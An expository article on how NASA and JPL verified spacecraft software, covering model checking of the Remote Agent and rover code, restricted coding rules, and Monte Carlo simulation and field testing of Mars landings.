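The model checking group at Ames heard on Tuesday that something had gone wrong and offered to help. On Friday morning the Remote Agent team gave them the executive's source code and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find the bug. The group decided to finish before the team came back from JPL on Monday, so that nobody who knew the answer could influence them. They called this a "clean room" experiment. The group already knew that the team had found the bug using data from the spacecraft, and that it had something to do with signals exchanged between a planner process and an executive process.

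According to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, the group received 10,000 lines of Lisp and split in two. One half began reading the code on Friday afternoon, and by Saturday afternoon they had picked out about 700 lines that looked questionable. They gave these to the other half and explained how the code was organised, but did not say where they suspected the bug was. The second half spent most of their time working out what the code did. By Sunday morning they had written a small Java model of the suspicious part and run it through Java PathFinder, a tool the group had built to translate Java programs into PROMELA. SPIN then found a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight.

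Building the model took about two hours, compared with 12 person-weeks in 1997, but the second task was much easier. People in both halves of the group had noticed that the code looked like the daemon's, which Havelund and colleagues say helped greatly in narrowing the search. Human readers who had already seen the same mistake narrowed 10,000 lines to a few suspicious ones. The model checker then confirmed their suspicion with a trace of exactly how the two tasks could get stuck. This was useful because a reader who suspects a race can easily be wrong about whether it can happen. We can't tell from that weekend how long the group would have needed to find an unfamiliar bug.

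The group took on a similar challenge from Honeywell, whose aircraft operating system, DEOS, had an error that testing had missed. DEOS was supposed to keep each program within its share of processor time. Honeywell asked whether the group could find the error by model checking without being told any specifics, and Lowry reports that they found a subtle mistake in how DEOS managed the time budgets. This adds to the evidence because DEOS was a different program from a different organisation, although the group again knew that there was an error to find.

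### What the checks left out

The group could not have found the in-flight deadlock in 1997 because nobody had yet written the code that contained it. They also weren't responsible for checking the whole executive. Havelund and colleagues explain that the aim was to evaluate the technique, not to validate the Remote Agent, and that they didn't have the resources for a full analysis.

Lowry's figures give an idea of the cost. He estimates that one person could analyse 30 lines of source code a day in 1997. At that rate, 10,000 lines would take 333 working days, and part of the work would need repeating whenever the programmers changed the code. (He puts the rate at 1,000 lines a day by 2002, after the group had developed tools that worked directly on Java programs.)

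The error trace from 1997 showed precisely what was wrong with checking a counter and then going to sleep. It would have been less work for a programmer who knew about the trace to look for the same pattern in all new code. People who remembered the old error recognised it by reading the new code during the weekend exercise, but nobody with that knowledge seems to have looked for it before the flight.

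The Remote Agent team's own tests had a related gap, because the team chose test cases to exercise the models of the spacecraft and tested the general machinery that used those models only as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues conclude that the machinery should have had a thorough formal analysis, especially the executive, with its many concurrent tasks. The machinery stays the same from one mission to the next while the models change, so several missions could share the expense of analyzing it.

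A second limitation, which applies even to checked code, is that SPIN's result is about the model, and the group had not proved that their model behaved like the program. A model can allow behaviour that the program doesn't, which leads to false alarms, or omit behaviour that the program has, which can hide real errors. In 1997 the researchers could rule out false alarms by finding each of the five errors in the Lisp code. They had no similar way to find errors missing from the model, and they acknowledge that they may have lost some when they simplified the program.

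In the real program, the event counter can increase without limit, which would give the model infinitely many states. For the weekend exercise, the group made it count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If three events arrived between two checks of this counter, its value would be unchanged, and the task in the model would wait where the real one would continue. Tasks that strictly take turns should never get three events ahead of each other, so the simplification was probably harmless here, but the group had not proved this.

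They later produced a safer version with a tool that simplifies Java programs automatically. It drops the counter and keeps only the answer to a yes-or-no question: is the value that the task remembers equal to the current value? The tool then has to work out how each step of the program changes the answer. Write r for the remembered value and c for the current one, and suppose that an event adds one to c:

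- If r = c before the event, r can't equal c + 1, so the answer changes to "no".
- If r ≠ c before the event, r might or might not equal c + 1, so the model allows both answers.

An automatic theorem prover checks this reasoning. The resulting model includes everything the program can do at that step and possibly more, so it may cause false alarms but won't hide an error. If a model checker finds no violation of a property in such a model, the program doesn't violate that property either. The user still has to choose which questions to keep, and a poor choice gives a model too crude to be useful.

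Lowry explains that model checking works only on a closed system, so engineers must also model the program's surroundings by adding a simulated environment that offers every input the program might receive. They can include lost messages, like the one on 21 May, by allowing each message in the model either to arrive or to be lost. If they leave out the possibility of loss, even an exhaustive search of the model will never reach the situation that occurred in flight.

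Garret blames the deadlock on an assumption that programmers would stay within the executive's language. He says he had designed the language so that programs written in it could not have races or deadlocks, and that the team had a formal proof of this. But one programmer couldn't find a way to do what he needed in the language, so he called a lower-level Lisp function directly, and the proof no longer applied. Garret takes the blame because he had never told the programmer that this was forbidden.

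His "formal proof" sounds stronger than the work Havelund and colleagues describe, a search of a simplified model that found five errors. The rest of his account is plausible, though. The published fragment of the flight code refers to the event counter with syntax Lisp programmers use to reach a package's internals. The language provided safe constructs but didn't stop programmers from bypassing them.

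## Restricting a language so that programs can be analysed

Restricting a language, as Garret did for the executive, lets a tool establish more about programs written in it, but people will sometimes want to do things that the restricted language can't express.

### What no tool can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could use it to write a program, call it Contrary, that takes the text of any program and determines whether that program would finish if it received its own text. Contrary then loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary receives its own text, it loops if the procedure's answer is that it will finish, and finishes if the answer is that it won't, so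 the procedure is wrong either way.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether its results have a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. For example, no tool can decide for every program whether it will never output a command to open the fuel valve.

A tool can still give a definite answer for many individual programs, as long as its users accept an occasional inconclusive result or false alarm. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a tool could in principle search them all, but one megabyte of memory has 2<sup>8,388,608</sup> possible configurations, a number with about 2.5 million digits. A complete search is therefore practical only for a system that is small or very regular.

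Glück and Holzmann (2002) explain in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification* that PROMELA, SPIN's modelling language, allows only finite models. Flight programmers don't write their software in PROMELA, but many restrict an ordinary language, usually C, by avoiding the features that make it hard to analyse.

### Ten rules for C

Most coding guidelines contain well over a hundred rules and have little effect on what programmers do, according to Holzmann, in *The Power of Ten*. He worked at JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software and proposed just ten rules for safety-critical C, specific enough for a tool to check. Several of them make a particular analysis possible:

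| Restriction | What a tool can then establish |
|---|---|
| Every loop has a fixed upper limit | No loop runs for ever, and the longest possible run has a limit |
| No function calls itself, directly or through other functions | The memory that active function calls need has a maximum |
| The program requests no new memory after start-up | The program stays within the memory set aside for it |
| No function pointers, which let a program choose while running which function to call | Each call has a known destination, so the tool can confirm that no function calls itself |

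Programmers must also rewrite any code that triggers a warning from the compiler or an analysis tool, even if the warning is wrong. Holzmann explains that many developers have dismissed a warning and realised much later that it was right.

Take a program that checks a list of waiting commands. Each entry in the list holds a command and the location of the next entry, and the last entry points to nothing. In unrestricted form, the program might be:

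```
entry = first
while entry is not empty:
    check(entry)
    entry = next(entry)
```

A loop that follows a linked list from one entry to the next finishes if the list has an end. But if a fault elsewhere in the program makes the seventh entry point back to the third, the loop will go round those five entries for ever. To prove that the loop always finishes, someone would have to examine all the code that can change the list and show that none of it can create a circle.

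The restricted form adds a counter, here for a list that should never have more than 50 entries:

```
entry = first
count = 0
while entry is not empty and count < 50:
    check(entry)
    entry = next(entry)
    count = count + 1
if entry is not empty:
    report an error
```

A tool can prove that this loop ends by reading these few lines. The counter starts at 0, rises by one on each pass, and changes nowhere else, so there are at most 50 passes whatever the list contains. If one pass takes at most 20 microseconds, the whole loop takes at most 1 millisecond. (The function that does the checking has to obey the same rules, or one pass might never end.)

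The proof doesn't show that the program checks the commands correctly or that 50 is the right limit. If operators ever have a good reason to send 51 commands, the restricted program will report an error where the unrestricted one would have worked.

Proving that a structure never contains a circle can be hard. In *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, Groce, Havelund and colleagues describe three months' work at JPL using a theorem prover on the design of a file system, the software that organises stored data. They proved more than 230 theorems, but established only the partial correctness of the function that creates a directory. One of the main difficulties was proving that the file system always stayed free of circles.

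Holzmann's memory rule would not by itself have prevented the fault that struck the Spirit rover in 2004. Eighteen Martian days after landing, Spirit stopped communicating normally and began restarting repeatedly. Its file system requested memory according to the number of files in storage, including deleted ones, and eventually needed more than the rover had. The rule allows these requests because the file system made them while starting up. To prevent the fault, the amount of memory also had to be fixed in advance, and JPL's laboratory built its next file system that way.

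### From ten rules to a standard

Holzmann's ten rules don't cover the interaction of concurrent tasks, which had stalled the Remote Agent. JPL's C coding standard (2009) added rules for this. For example, tasks that must hold two locks at once should all take them in the same order. Otherwise, one task could hold lock A while waiting for B, and another could hold B while waiting for A.

That rule would not have prevented the deadlock on Deep Space 1, where the tasks missed a signal. Another rule in the standard, that tasks should communicate by messages, might have. A message normally stays in a queue until the receiving task reads it, even if the task was not awake when the message arrived. But messages can still be lost if the queue fills up.

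The standard has 31 rules for mission-critical code. JPL expected that following them in new code would have no measurable effect on cost or schedule, but making old code comply takes more work. A project that wants to break a mandatory rule has to convince outside software experts.

The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, had more code than all earlier Mars missions combined. Holzmann (2014) reports in *Mars Code* that the rover's team ran four analysis tools over all of the code every night, and that their findings overlapped surprisingly little. In 145 code reviews, the team considered about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 reports from tools, and changed the code in response to about 84 percent of them. The rate was nearly the same for people and tools, so most of the tools' reports were not noise. The figures don't show how many of the changes prevented a failure.

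### Fixed tasks and guaranteed deadlines

Even a task that is sure to finish may finish too late because other tasks are using the processor. The Ravenscar profile makes this easier to check for programs in Ada, a language common in aircraft and spacecraft. Ada specialists drew it up at a workshop in Ravenscar, Yorkshire, in 1997. A program that follows the profile can't create or stop tasks while running, and each task has a fixed priority. Tasks can share data only in simple, predictable ways.

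Suppose a program has three tasks, listed here from the highest priority to the lowest:

| Task | Runs every | Needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 10 ms | 2 ms |
| Radio | 20 ms | 5 ms |
| Camera | 50 ms | 12 ms |

The camera task has to wait whenever either of the others is ready. Its longest response time R satisfies

R = 12 + 2 × ⌈R/10⌉ + 5 × ⌈R/20⌉

where the brackets mean "round up". The equation adds the camera's own work to the time taken by every run of the other tasks that can begin before the camera task finishes. To solve it, start with R = 12 and keep putting the result back in:

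- R = 12 gives 12 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 21
- R = 21 gives 12 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 28
- R = 28 gives 12 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 28

The camera task always finishes within 28 milliseconds, well before it has to run again. If the tasks share data, the engineer also adds the longest time that a lower-priority task can make a higher-priority one wait. If the program could create new tasks at will, the engineer couldn't write the equation, because the number of terms would be unknown. The equation also includes a figure for each task's own work, which an engineer can calculate only if the task's loops have limits.

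### Languages for plans

Autonomous software also carries out plans, and engineers can restrict the language used to write the plans instead of the programming language. NASA's Ames Research Center helped develop PLEXIL, a language for writing plans for spacecraft and robots. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of steps, each with conditions for when it starts, ends, repeats or fails. A driving step might start when the battery is more than half full, end when the rover arrives, and fail if the rover tilts by more than 20 degrees.

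Researchers defined PLEXIL's rules of execution mathematically and used a theorem prover to show that they are deterministic, meaning that the same plan with the same sequence of outside events always runs in the same way. Testing a plan on one sequence therefore shows what it will do whenever that sequence recurs. Tests of the Remote Agent's executive could not show this, because its behaviour also depended on when the scheduler switched between tasks. The proof applies to the definition of PLEXIL, so the software that runs the plans has to follow that definition. A PLEXIL plan may also run for ever, because its steps can repeat.

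### Checking a model of the spacecraft

Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis software, relied on a model that described the spacecraft's components without giving a procedure for diagnosing them. In the example that Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, give, a valve has four modes: open, closed, stuck open and stuck closed. The flow through it is off, low, nominal or high, and the current command is to open, to close or to do nothing. The model contains statements such as these:

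- If the valve is closed, the flow is off.
- If the valve is closed and receives the command to open, it will next be open or stuck.

The valve has at most 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations of values. Because a component can fail at any moment, the number of combinations grows very quickly as engineers add components, but the model remains finite.

Pecheur and Simmons wrote a program that translates Livingstone's models for SMV, a model checker from Carnegie Mellon University. SPIN examines states one at a time, but SMV works with a logical condition that describes a set of states. The condition "the valve is closed", for instance, covers every state of the spacecraft with that valve closed. SMV repeatedly calculates the set of states the system can reach in one more step, until the set stops growing.

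This suited Livingstone's models well. One described a plant for making spacecraft fuel from the Martian atmosphere and had 10<sup>50</sup> states, yet SMV could process it in less than a minute. A program that examined a million states per second would need 10<sup>44</sup> seconds. SMV's task was easier than one might expect from the number of states, because the plant could reach every state within three steps.

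Pecheur and Simmons checked that the models were consistent and complete, and that each component could reach each of its modes. They did not look for deadlocks, which would make no sense in such models because a component can always change its state by failing. Suppose one statement moves a valve from closed to open when it receives a command, and another moves it from closed to a locked mode when the power drops. If the command arrives just as the power drops, the model is inconsistent because it requires the valve to be in two modes at once. SMV can find this conflict without anyone having to think of testing a command during a power failure.

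They found several bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which the team had already tested extensively. They call the bugs minor, so the result shows that the method could add to ordinary testing, but not that it averted a serious failure.

They did not check Livingstone's reasoning engine. It stays basically the same across applications, so they thought users could trust it as programmers trust a compiler. But the part of the Remote Agent that stalled, its executive, was also general-purpose software.

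Even a perfect engine will give wrong answers if its model is wrong. If a real valve can stick half open but the model allows only "stuck open" and "stuck closed", the engine can't diagnose that fault correctly. SMV would not report a problem, because a model can be consistent and complete in this sense and still omit something about the hardware. Pecheur and Simmons acknowledge that their method can't establish that Livingstone will identify a situation correctly, though it can show that the available information is insufficient.

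### Checking the code as built

Unlike the Livingstone models, ordinary flight code is not simple enough to translate directly, and a hand-made model of it can be wrong or out of date. Glück and Holzmann note that developers easily dismiss an error found in a model because they know the program has changed since. In model extraction, a tool produces the model from the source code, so engineers can repeat the check after every change.

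Glück and Holzmann tried to apply this to the C code on Deep Space 1, which was separate from the Remote Agent's Lisp. They began with the module that sent data to Earth, which had about 6,300 lines and a defect they already knew about. They replaced the spacecraft's hardware with simple routines that could return any possible response, then checked that every command to purge old data would eventually take effect. Within seconds, SPIN found the known defect, in which a full message queue caused the command to be lost. It also found that a steady stream of more urgent messages could postpone the purge forever.

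The next module ran command sequences sent from the ground, and here SPIN found a race:

1. A command arrives to stop a running sequence. The controller confirms that the sequence is running and passes the command to another task.
2. Before that task acts, a command arrives to start the same sequence. The controller finds it still running and rejects the command.
3. The other task stops the sequence.

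The sequence is now stopped, although the latest command was to start it. Operators would be unlikely to send the two commands so close together, but fault protection might. It usually stops all sequences when it responds to a fault, and it might then have to restart one of them immediately. Glück and Holzmann couldn't tell whether this timing could occur in flight.

They got these results by writing small controllers by hand and letting SPIN call the original C code directly, although they had expected to need extracted models. The study is therefore better evidence for running real code under a model checker than for model extraction.

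Holzmann and Joshi (2004), in *Model-Driven Software Verification*, took this approach further on the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. They checked the arbiter, 3,000 lines of C that decided which of 11 tasks could use each of 15 shared resources. For example, it had to take the drive motors away from one task if another needed to communicate with Earth. Checking all the tasks and resources together was out of reach, so they tried three tasks competing for three resources:

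| What SPIN checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made model | 272,068 | 2.2 s |
| Original C code | 11,453,800 | 1,458 s |
| Original C code with abstraction | 261,543 | 5.1 s |

The abstraction made the search nearly 300 times faster. SPIN still ran the real code with all its data, but it compared only details chosen by the user when checking whether it had seen a state before. The user can choose badly. Holzmann and Joshi give the example of two counters that both start at 0 and rise together, one returning to 0 after 2 and the other after 3. To check whether their sum is always even, a user has SPIN compare only whether the sum is odd or even. After one step the counters are at 1 and 1. The sum is even, as it was at the start, so SPIN treats the state as already seen and stops. It therefore misses the odd sum two steps later, when the counters are at 0 and 3.

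To avoid this, any two states that SPIN treats as the same must have matching next states. The states (0, 0) and (2, 2) both have even sums, but the first leads to an even sum and the second to an odd one.

There are 75,075 ways to choose three of the 11 tasks and three of the 15 resources. If each choice took 5.1 seconds, SPIN could check them all in about four and a half days, compared with three and a half years without the abstraction. The checks would still miss an error that required four tasks. Holzmann and Joshi accept that such checks build confidence but can't prove the whole arbiter correct.

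For Curiosity, JPL automatically extracted models of critical algorithms that involved several concurrent tasks. NASA's rules prevented publication of the flight code, so *Mars Code* demonstrates the method on a shared-queue algorithm that had been published with a proof of correctness. Researchers had needed months with a theorem prover to discover that both the algorithm and the proof were flawed. With automatic extraction, a single command found a flaw in about 12 seconds. The largest subsystem JPL analysed, 45,000 lines of data-management code, still needed a model written by hand with help from the subsystem's designer.

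Other automatic tools did worse on JPL's file systems. Groce and colleagues tried BLAST and MAGIC, which derive a simplified model from C code, on four file and storage modules, and both failed on all four. CBMC, which checks all runs of a program up to a chosen length, failed on three and gave limited results on the fourth. Running the real code under SPIN and with random inputs worked much better, and this kind of automated testing revealed hundreds of errors. Groce and colleagues judged that they lacked the means to produce a complete proof.

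Their account ends in 2013, and CBMC has since become more widely useful. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have used it on C code, and in 2025 contributors were using Kani, a tool that ran on CBMC, to check parts of the standard library of Rust, a newer programming language. CBMC writes out each loop a fixed number of times, so it benefits from Holzmann's rule that every loop should have a limit. People still have to write the properties to be checked and describe the program's surroundings.

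### Whether the lost flexibility is worth it

Language restrictions sometimes rule out a tool or a team's existing work. SPARK, a form of Ada designed for proof, might have made some properties of Curiosity's file system easier to establish. But the mission's software was entirely in C and C++, which Groce and colleagues say made SPARK impossible to use.

The restriction that makes an autonomous planner's plans possible to check also prevents it from improvising, because it can schedule only the activities in its model. Suppose a valve freezes and the spacecraft could thaw it by turning that side towards the sun. An engineer on the ground might think of this, but the planner won't find the solution unless its model includes the fact that sunlight warms valves, even if the model already covers turning the spacecraft and opening the valve.

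Holzmann replies that strict limits are worth accepting when lives or a mission depend on the code, because they let engineers show more convincingly that it will work. He compares the rules to a seat belt, which is uncomfortable at first but soon becomes a habit. He says JPL's developers were initially reluctant but often found that the rules made their code clearer. Cofer, Whalen and Miller report a similar benefit from checking designs before they become code. On one project, engineers came to check properties after every design change, and the team corrected 98 errors in the early design models.

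This argument is strong when applied to a file system or an arbiter, because engineers can describe its job completely in advance. It is weaker for a planner, because people want autonomy partly for situations they haven't foreseen. The Remote Agent's standby state partly addressed this by giving people on Earth time to improvise if the software couldn't make a new plan, but standby works only where a spacecraft can safely wait.

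## Monte Carlo simulation and field tests for landing on Mars

A spacecraft falling towards Mars can't wait for instructions, so its landing software has to work the first time, even though nobody knows the exact air density and winds beforehand. Model checking suits this problem poorly because quantities like wind speed and position vary continuously and their effects build up over several minutes. Engineers instead simulate the landing thousands of times and count how often it fails.

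### Why nobody can rehearse the whole landing

Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell (2018), in *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing*, give the planned timetable for the Perseverance rover, counted from the moment it met the atmosphere:

- 85 seconds: heating peaks
- 96 seconds: deceleration peaks
- 230 seconds: the parachute opens
- 256 seconds: the heat shield drops away
- 356 seconds: the craft drops out of its back shell and parachute and descends on its engines
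- 390 to 410 seconds: the descent stage lowers the rover on cables

Engineers can test most of the equipment separately on Earth, but the tests need incompatible conditions. Air at the Martian surface is less than 2 percent as dense as air at sea level on Earth. Engineers have to test a parachute tens of kilometres up to open it at a realistic speed in air that thin, which is too high to test a landing under the same conditions. They can test the engines and radar near the ground, but the air there is far too dense and gravity is more than two and a half times as strong as on Mars.

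Separate tests also can't show how errors build up. If the parachute opens late, the engines must start when the craft is lower or moving faster, and the software has less time to correct its course. Burkhart and colleagues say that simulation is the only end-to-end representation of a landing other than the landing itself.

### Thousands of simulated landings

In Monte Carlo simulation, engineers run a simulation many times with randomly drawn conditions to estimate how often something goes wrong. In *InSight Entry, Descent and Landing Pre-Flight Performance Predictions*, Maddock, Dwyer Cianciolo and colleagues describe how they did this for InSight, a NASA lander that reached Mars in November 2018. A typical analysis had 8,001 runs, one with every input at its expected value and 8,000 with random variations. They varied the craft's arrival position and speed, air density, winds, the craft's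 mass and aerodynamics, parachute opening, sensor errors, and the thrusters' direction and thrust.

In outline, a run goes like this:

1. The computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity.
2. It calculates the forces on the craft and moves it forward by a fraction of a second.
3. It calculates what the sensors would read, including their errors.
4. The flight software receives these readings and issues commands.
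5. The simulated thrusters carry out the commands, and the process returns to step 2 until the craft reaches the ground.

Step 4 uses the real flight software from Lockheed Martin, which built InSight. The team linked this software directly into the simulation, so a mistake in the guidance code can cause a simulated crash, but only if the simulation includes the situation that triggers it.

Step 3 needs a model of each sensor. Williams, Brandenburg and colleagues, in *Validation of Linear Covariance Techniques for Mars Entry, Descent, and Landing*, model an altimeter roughly like this:

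reading = true distance × (1 + scale error) + fixed error + error from uneven ground + noise

Suppose a lander is 2,000 m above flat ground, and the computer has drawn a scale error of +0.05 percent and a fixed error of −0.8 m for this run. If the noise is +3 m for one reading, the altimeter reads 2,000 × 1.0005 − 0.8 + 3 = 2,003.2 m. The noise changes with every reading, but the scale and fixed errors stay the same for the whole run.

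The InSight team compared the results with a list of limits. For example, at least 99 percent of the simulated landers had to touch down with a vertical speed below 3.4 metres per second, and the team wanted a further margin of 0.1 metres per second. In one early set of runs, 99 percent touched down below 2.78 metres per second.

The runs also helped the team choose how steeply InSight should enter the atmosphere. The team changed the planned angle from 12.5 to 12 degrees below the horizontal, which reduced the peak heating. The change also slightly reduced the load on the parachute, which had a limit of 15,000 pounds. In a simulated global dust storm, 99 percent of runs stayed below 15,060 pounds at 12.5 degrees and below 14,990 pounds at 12 degrees.

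### What a clean set of runs proves

Suppose a lander fails in a fraction p of simulated landings and the runs are independent. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n runs succeed with probability

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If p is large, a long series without a failure is unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a series would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

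(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent, or one landing in 333. With none in 8,000, it is 0.0375 percent, or one in about 2,700. To lower the bound to one in a million, engineers would need three million runs without a failure.

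The bound is higher if some runs fail, at about 6.3/n for two failures. At the 12-degree angle, the InSight team counted all 8,001 runs as successful with ordinary dust and 7,999 as successful in a global dust storm. The upper bound for the dust storm is therefore about 0.08 percent, or one in 1,270. The team assessed the danger from rocks and slopes separately, using a terrain map, and put the overall probability of a safe landing at about 99 percent in both dust conditions.

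These bounds apply to a real landing only if the simulated world matches the real one. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the real parachute will behave in a way that the model doesn't allow, and that the lander will crash if it does. After 8,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the total chance of a crash is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000375 ≈ 1.04 percent

If there is a 1 percent chance that the parachute model has an error that would make a real landing fail, the upper bound on the chance of failure would still be 1.0003 percent after a million clean runs. The 992,000 runs beyond the first 8,000 barely lower it, because they all use the same parachute model. The runs also can't show whether the chance of a model error is 1 percent or 10 percent. To estimate that chance, engineers have to compare the model with evidence from outside the simulation.

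NASA's Mars programme requires more than one complete simulation of each landing. For Perseverance, the Langley Research Center produced the official predictions with POST2, and JPL checked them with another program, DSENDS. Comparing the two programs' results is a good way to catch programming mistakes, but it does not reveal errors in data that both programs use, such as a table of air densities.

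According to Burkhart and colleagues, outside experts approve the atmosphere and terrain models, while thruster and sensor models have to agree with test data. JPL itself checks that DSENDS uses each model properly, assuming that someone else has made sure the model is correct.

InSight was the first mission to land during the Martian dust storm season, so its team repeated most analyses with atmosphere models for ordinary dust, a regional storm, a decaying storm and a global storm. This protects against choosing the wrong one of the four models, but the real atmosphere could still be unlike any of them.

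Engineers can also get some of the same statistics without thousands of simulation runs. Williams and colleagues calculated directly how small errors would spread around a planned path to the Martian surface, and their results agreed closely with 200 Monte Carlo runs. The direct calculation saves a great deal of computing early in a design, but it relies on the same assumptions about the sensors and the atmosphere as the Monte Carlo runs.

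### Finding a position over Jezero Crater

Perseverance's landing site, Jezero Crater, had cliffs, rocks and dune fields that a rover could not have driven out of. Earlier landers had needed wide, mostly flat sites because they couldn't steer around such hazards. *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (Johnson, 2021) reports that Perseverance's estimate of its position could be wrong by as much as 3.2 km while it was hanging from its parachute. Engineers reduced that error to about 40 m with terrain-relative navigation, in which an onboard computer compared pictures of the ground with a stored map.

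The map came from pictures taken by the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, as Cheng, Ansar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Making an Onboard Reference Map from MRO/CTX Imagery*. One layer showed the ground from above and another showed its height. During the descent, a camera took about one picture a second, starting at a height of up to 4,200 m. Between pictures, an inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation and acceleration, tracked the craft's movement.

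To match a picture to the map, the computer picked out small, distinctive patches. It used the craft's estimated height and tilt to redraw each patch as it would look from directly above. Then it slid each patch across the map and scored the match at each position.

A one-dimensional example shows how the score works. Take a patch three pixels wide and subtract its average brightness, which leaves +2, −1, −1. Suppose the corresponding strip of the map is 0, −1, +2, −1, −1, +1. At each position, multiply the overlapping numbers and add the results:

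| Patch starts at map pixel | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 − 2 + 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 + 1 − 1 | −2 |

The highest score is at pixel 3, where the patterns are the same. The real patches were two-dimensional and much larger, and the computer also adjusted for differences in contrast.

The computer had to begin with a wide search because the initial position error was large. It matched five patches in each of the first three pictures against a coarse map. Some of these matches could be wrong, since one patch of Martian ground can look like another. But correct matches all imply nearly the same position for the craft. If four matches put the craft 1.2 km east of its estimated position and a fifth puts it 2 km south, the fifth is probably wrong and the computer can discard it.

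With the error greatly reduced, the computer could search a much smaller area of a finer map. It now matched up to 150 patches per picture and combined the results with the inertial measurements. The whole process was meant to reduce the error to 40 m within ten seconds.

Johnson lists the conditions under which the system had to work. Among them were:

- a tilt of less than 45 degrees and a turning rate of less than 50 degrees per second
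- a downward speed of 60 to 115 metres per second and a sideways speed below 70
- the sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon
- slopes of less than 15 degrees and height differences of less than 150 m

The sun matters because shadows change how the ground looks. These limits defined the range the testers had to cover, beyond which the tests provided no evidence.

Before launch, engineers had used orbital pictures to identify hazards and mark safe targets on a map. Once the craft had calculated its position, other software selected the safest target that the craft could reach with its remaining fuel, and the engines steered towards it. The software could avoid only hazards on the map, so it couldn't have avoided a boulder that the engineers had failed to detect or infer from the pictures.

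The rest of the landing system came largely from the Curiosity rover. Johnson says that the new system's connection to it was simple and designed to "do no harm", and that the craft could still land without the new system. The craft would then have had no way to steer around the hazards of Jezero Crater.

### Simulation, hardware and field flights

The team tested terrain-relative navigation in three ways, which Johnson compares:

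| Test | What the team used | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Flight software and detailed models | Covering the full range of conditions, including thousands of random landings |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight electronics or close copies, fed with simulated inputs | Finding faults in the electronics and their connections, and running complete descents |
| Field flights | A close copy of the hardware over real ground | Checking the models against real terrain, sunlight and motion |

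The first field flights used helicopters, which carried the vision system over a wide range of terrain but couldn't descend like a Mars lander. In December 2014, the team therefore flew a prototype in California's Mojave Desert on Xombie, a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically. JPL gives its maximum height as 325 m. The vision system estimated the rocket's position, the guidance software calculated a new fuel-saving path, and the rocket followed it to a chosen landing point.

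The rocket flights tested whether the vision system and the guidance software could work together when an error in one affected the other. In the earlier helicopter tests, the vision system had only estimated a position. In JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021), the engineer Nikolas Trawny says that after the rocket flights the team knew the system would work during the fast vertical descent typical of Mars landings. That seems a little strong, because the system was meant to operate on Mars from 4,200 m down to about 2,000 m, far above the rocket's highest point.

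The Mars 2020 project adopted the technology in 2016, and the team then built the flight version. In 2019 they tested a copy on a helicopter over Death Valley. According to JPL's *NASA's Mars 2020 Mission Drops in on Death Valley* (2019), a crew of two flew a planned series of manoeuvres while the system collected and analysed pictures of the barren, mountainous ground. The flight was a final check that the finished hardware could find its position from real pictures. It did not test landing guidance, because the crew steered.

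Field flights are too few to reveal much about rare failures. By the exact form of the calculation above, two rocket flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. But field flights can expose mistakes in the simulation. For example, a few flights may be enough to show that real rock reflects sunlight differently from simulated rock, which running more simulated landings would not reveal.

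### The error budget and the result

Perseverance had to land within 60 m of the target it selected. Chen, Casoliva and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy*, explain how the team divided this allowance among three kinds of error:

- targeting error, from mistakes in the map, in the position found by the vision system, in the timing of its measurements or in the choice of target
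- knowledge error, from the growing uncertainty about the craft's position between the vision system's last measurement and touchdown
- control error, from the craft's failure to follow its intended path exactly

An error budget lets engineers test each part against its own limit and see how much a problem in one part affects the whole system. Independent errors usually combine to less than their sum, because they rarely all push the craft in the same direction. For instance, three independent errors of 20 m typically combine to √(20² + 20² + 20²) ≈ 35 m, not 60 m. This calculation doesn't hold if the errors have a common cause.

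The team filled in the budget from analysis, simulation and hardware tests. Shortly before landing, their best estimate of the accuracy was 33 m. Perseverance landed on 18 February 2021, and pictures taken afterwards showed it was 5 m from its target. An analysis of the flight data gave an error of 8.53 m or less.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the budget and the simulations were sound. The landing supports this, because a serious mistake in the map or the matching would probably have produced a much larger error. But a single landing in one day's weather provides little evidence about the worst landing in a thousand.

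The flight data also help check individual models. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) compares the data with POST2's predictions to learn where future missions need more work and where they can safely assume less uncertainty.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999 without sending any measurements from its descent. The project had decided not to transmit them because they would not have helped the spacecraft to land. The JPL Special Review Board nevertheless had little doubt about the probable cause, although it couldn't rule out others (*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, 2000).

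Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent could briefly trip the sensors, and the software did not clear this false signal. When it began checking for touchdown at a height of 40 m, it would have mistaken the old signal for a new one and shut down the engines. Even from a standstill, a lander falling 40 m on Mars hits the ground at √(2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 17 metres per second, five times InSight's touchdown speed limit.

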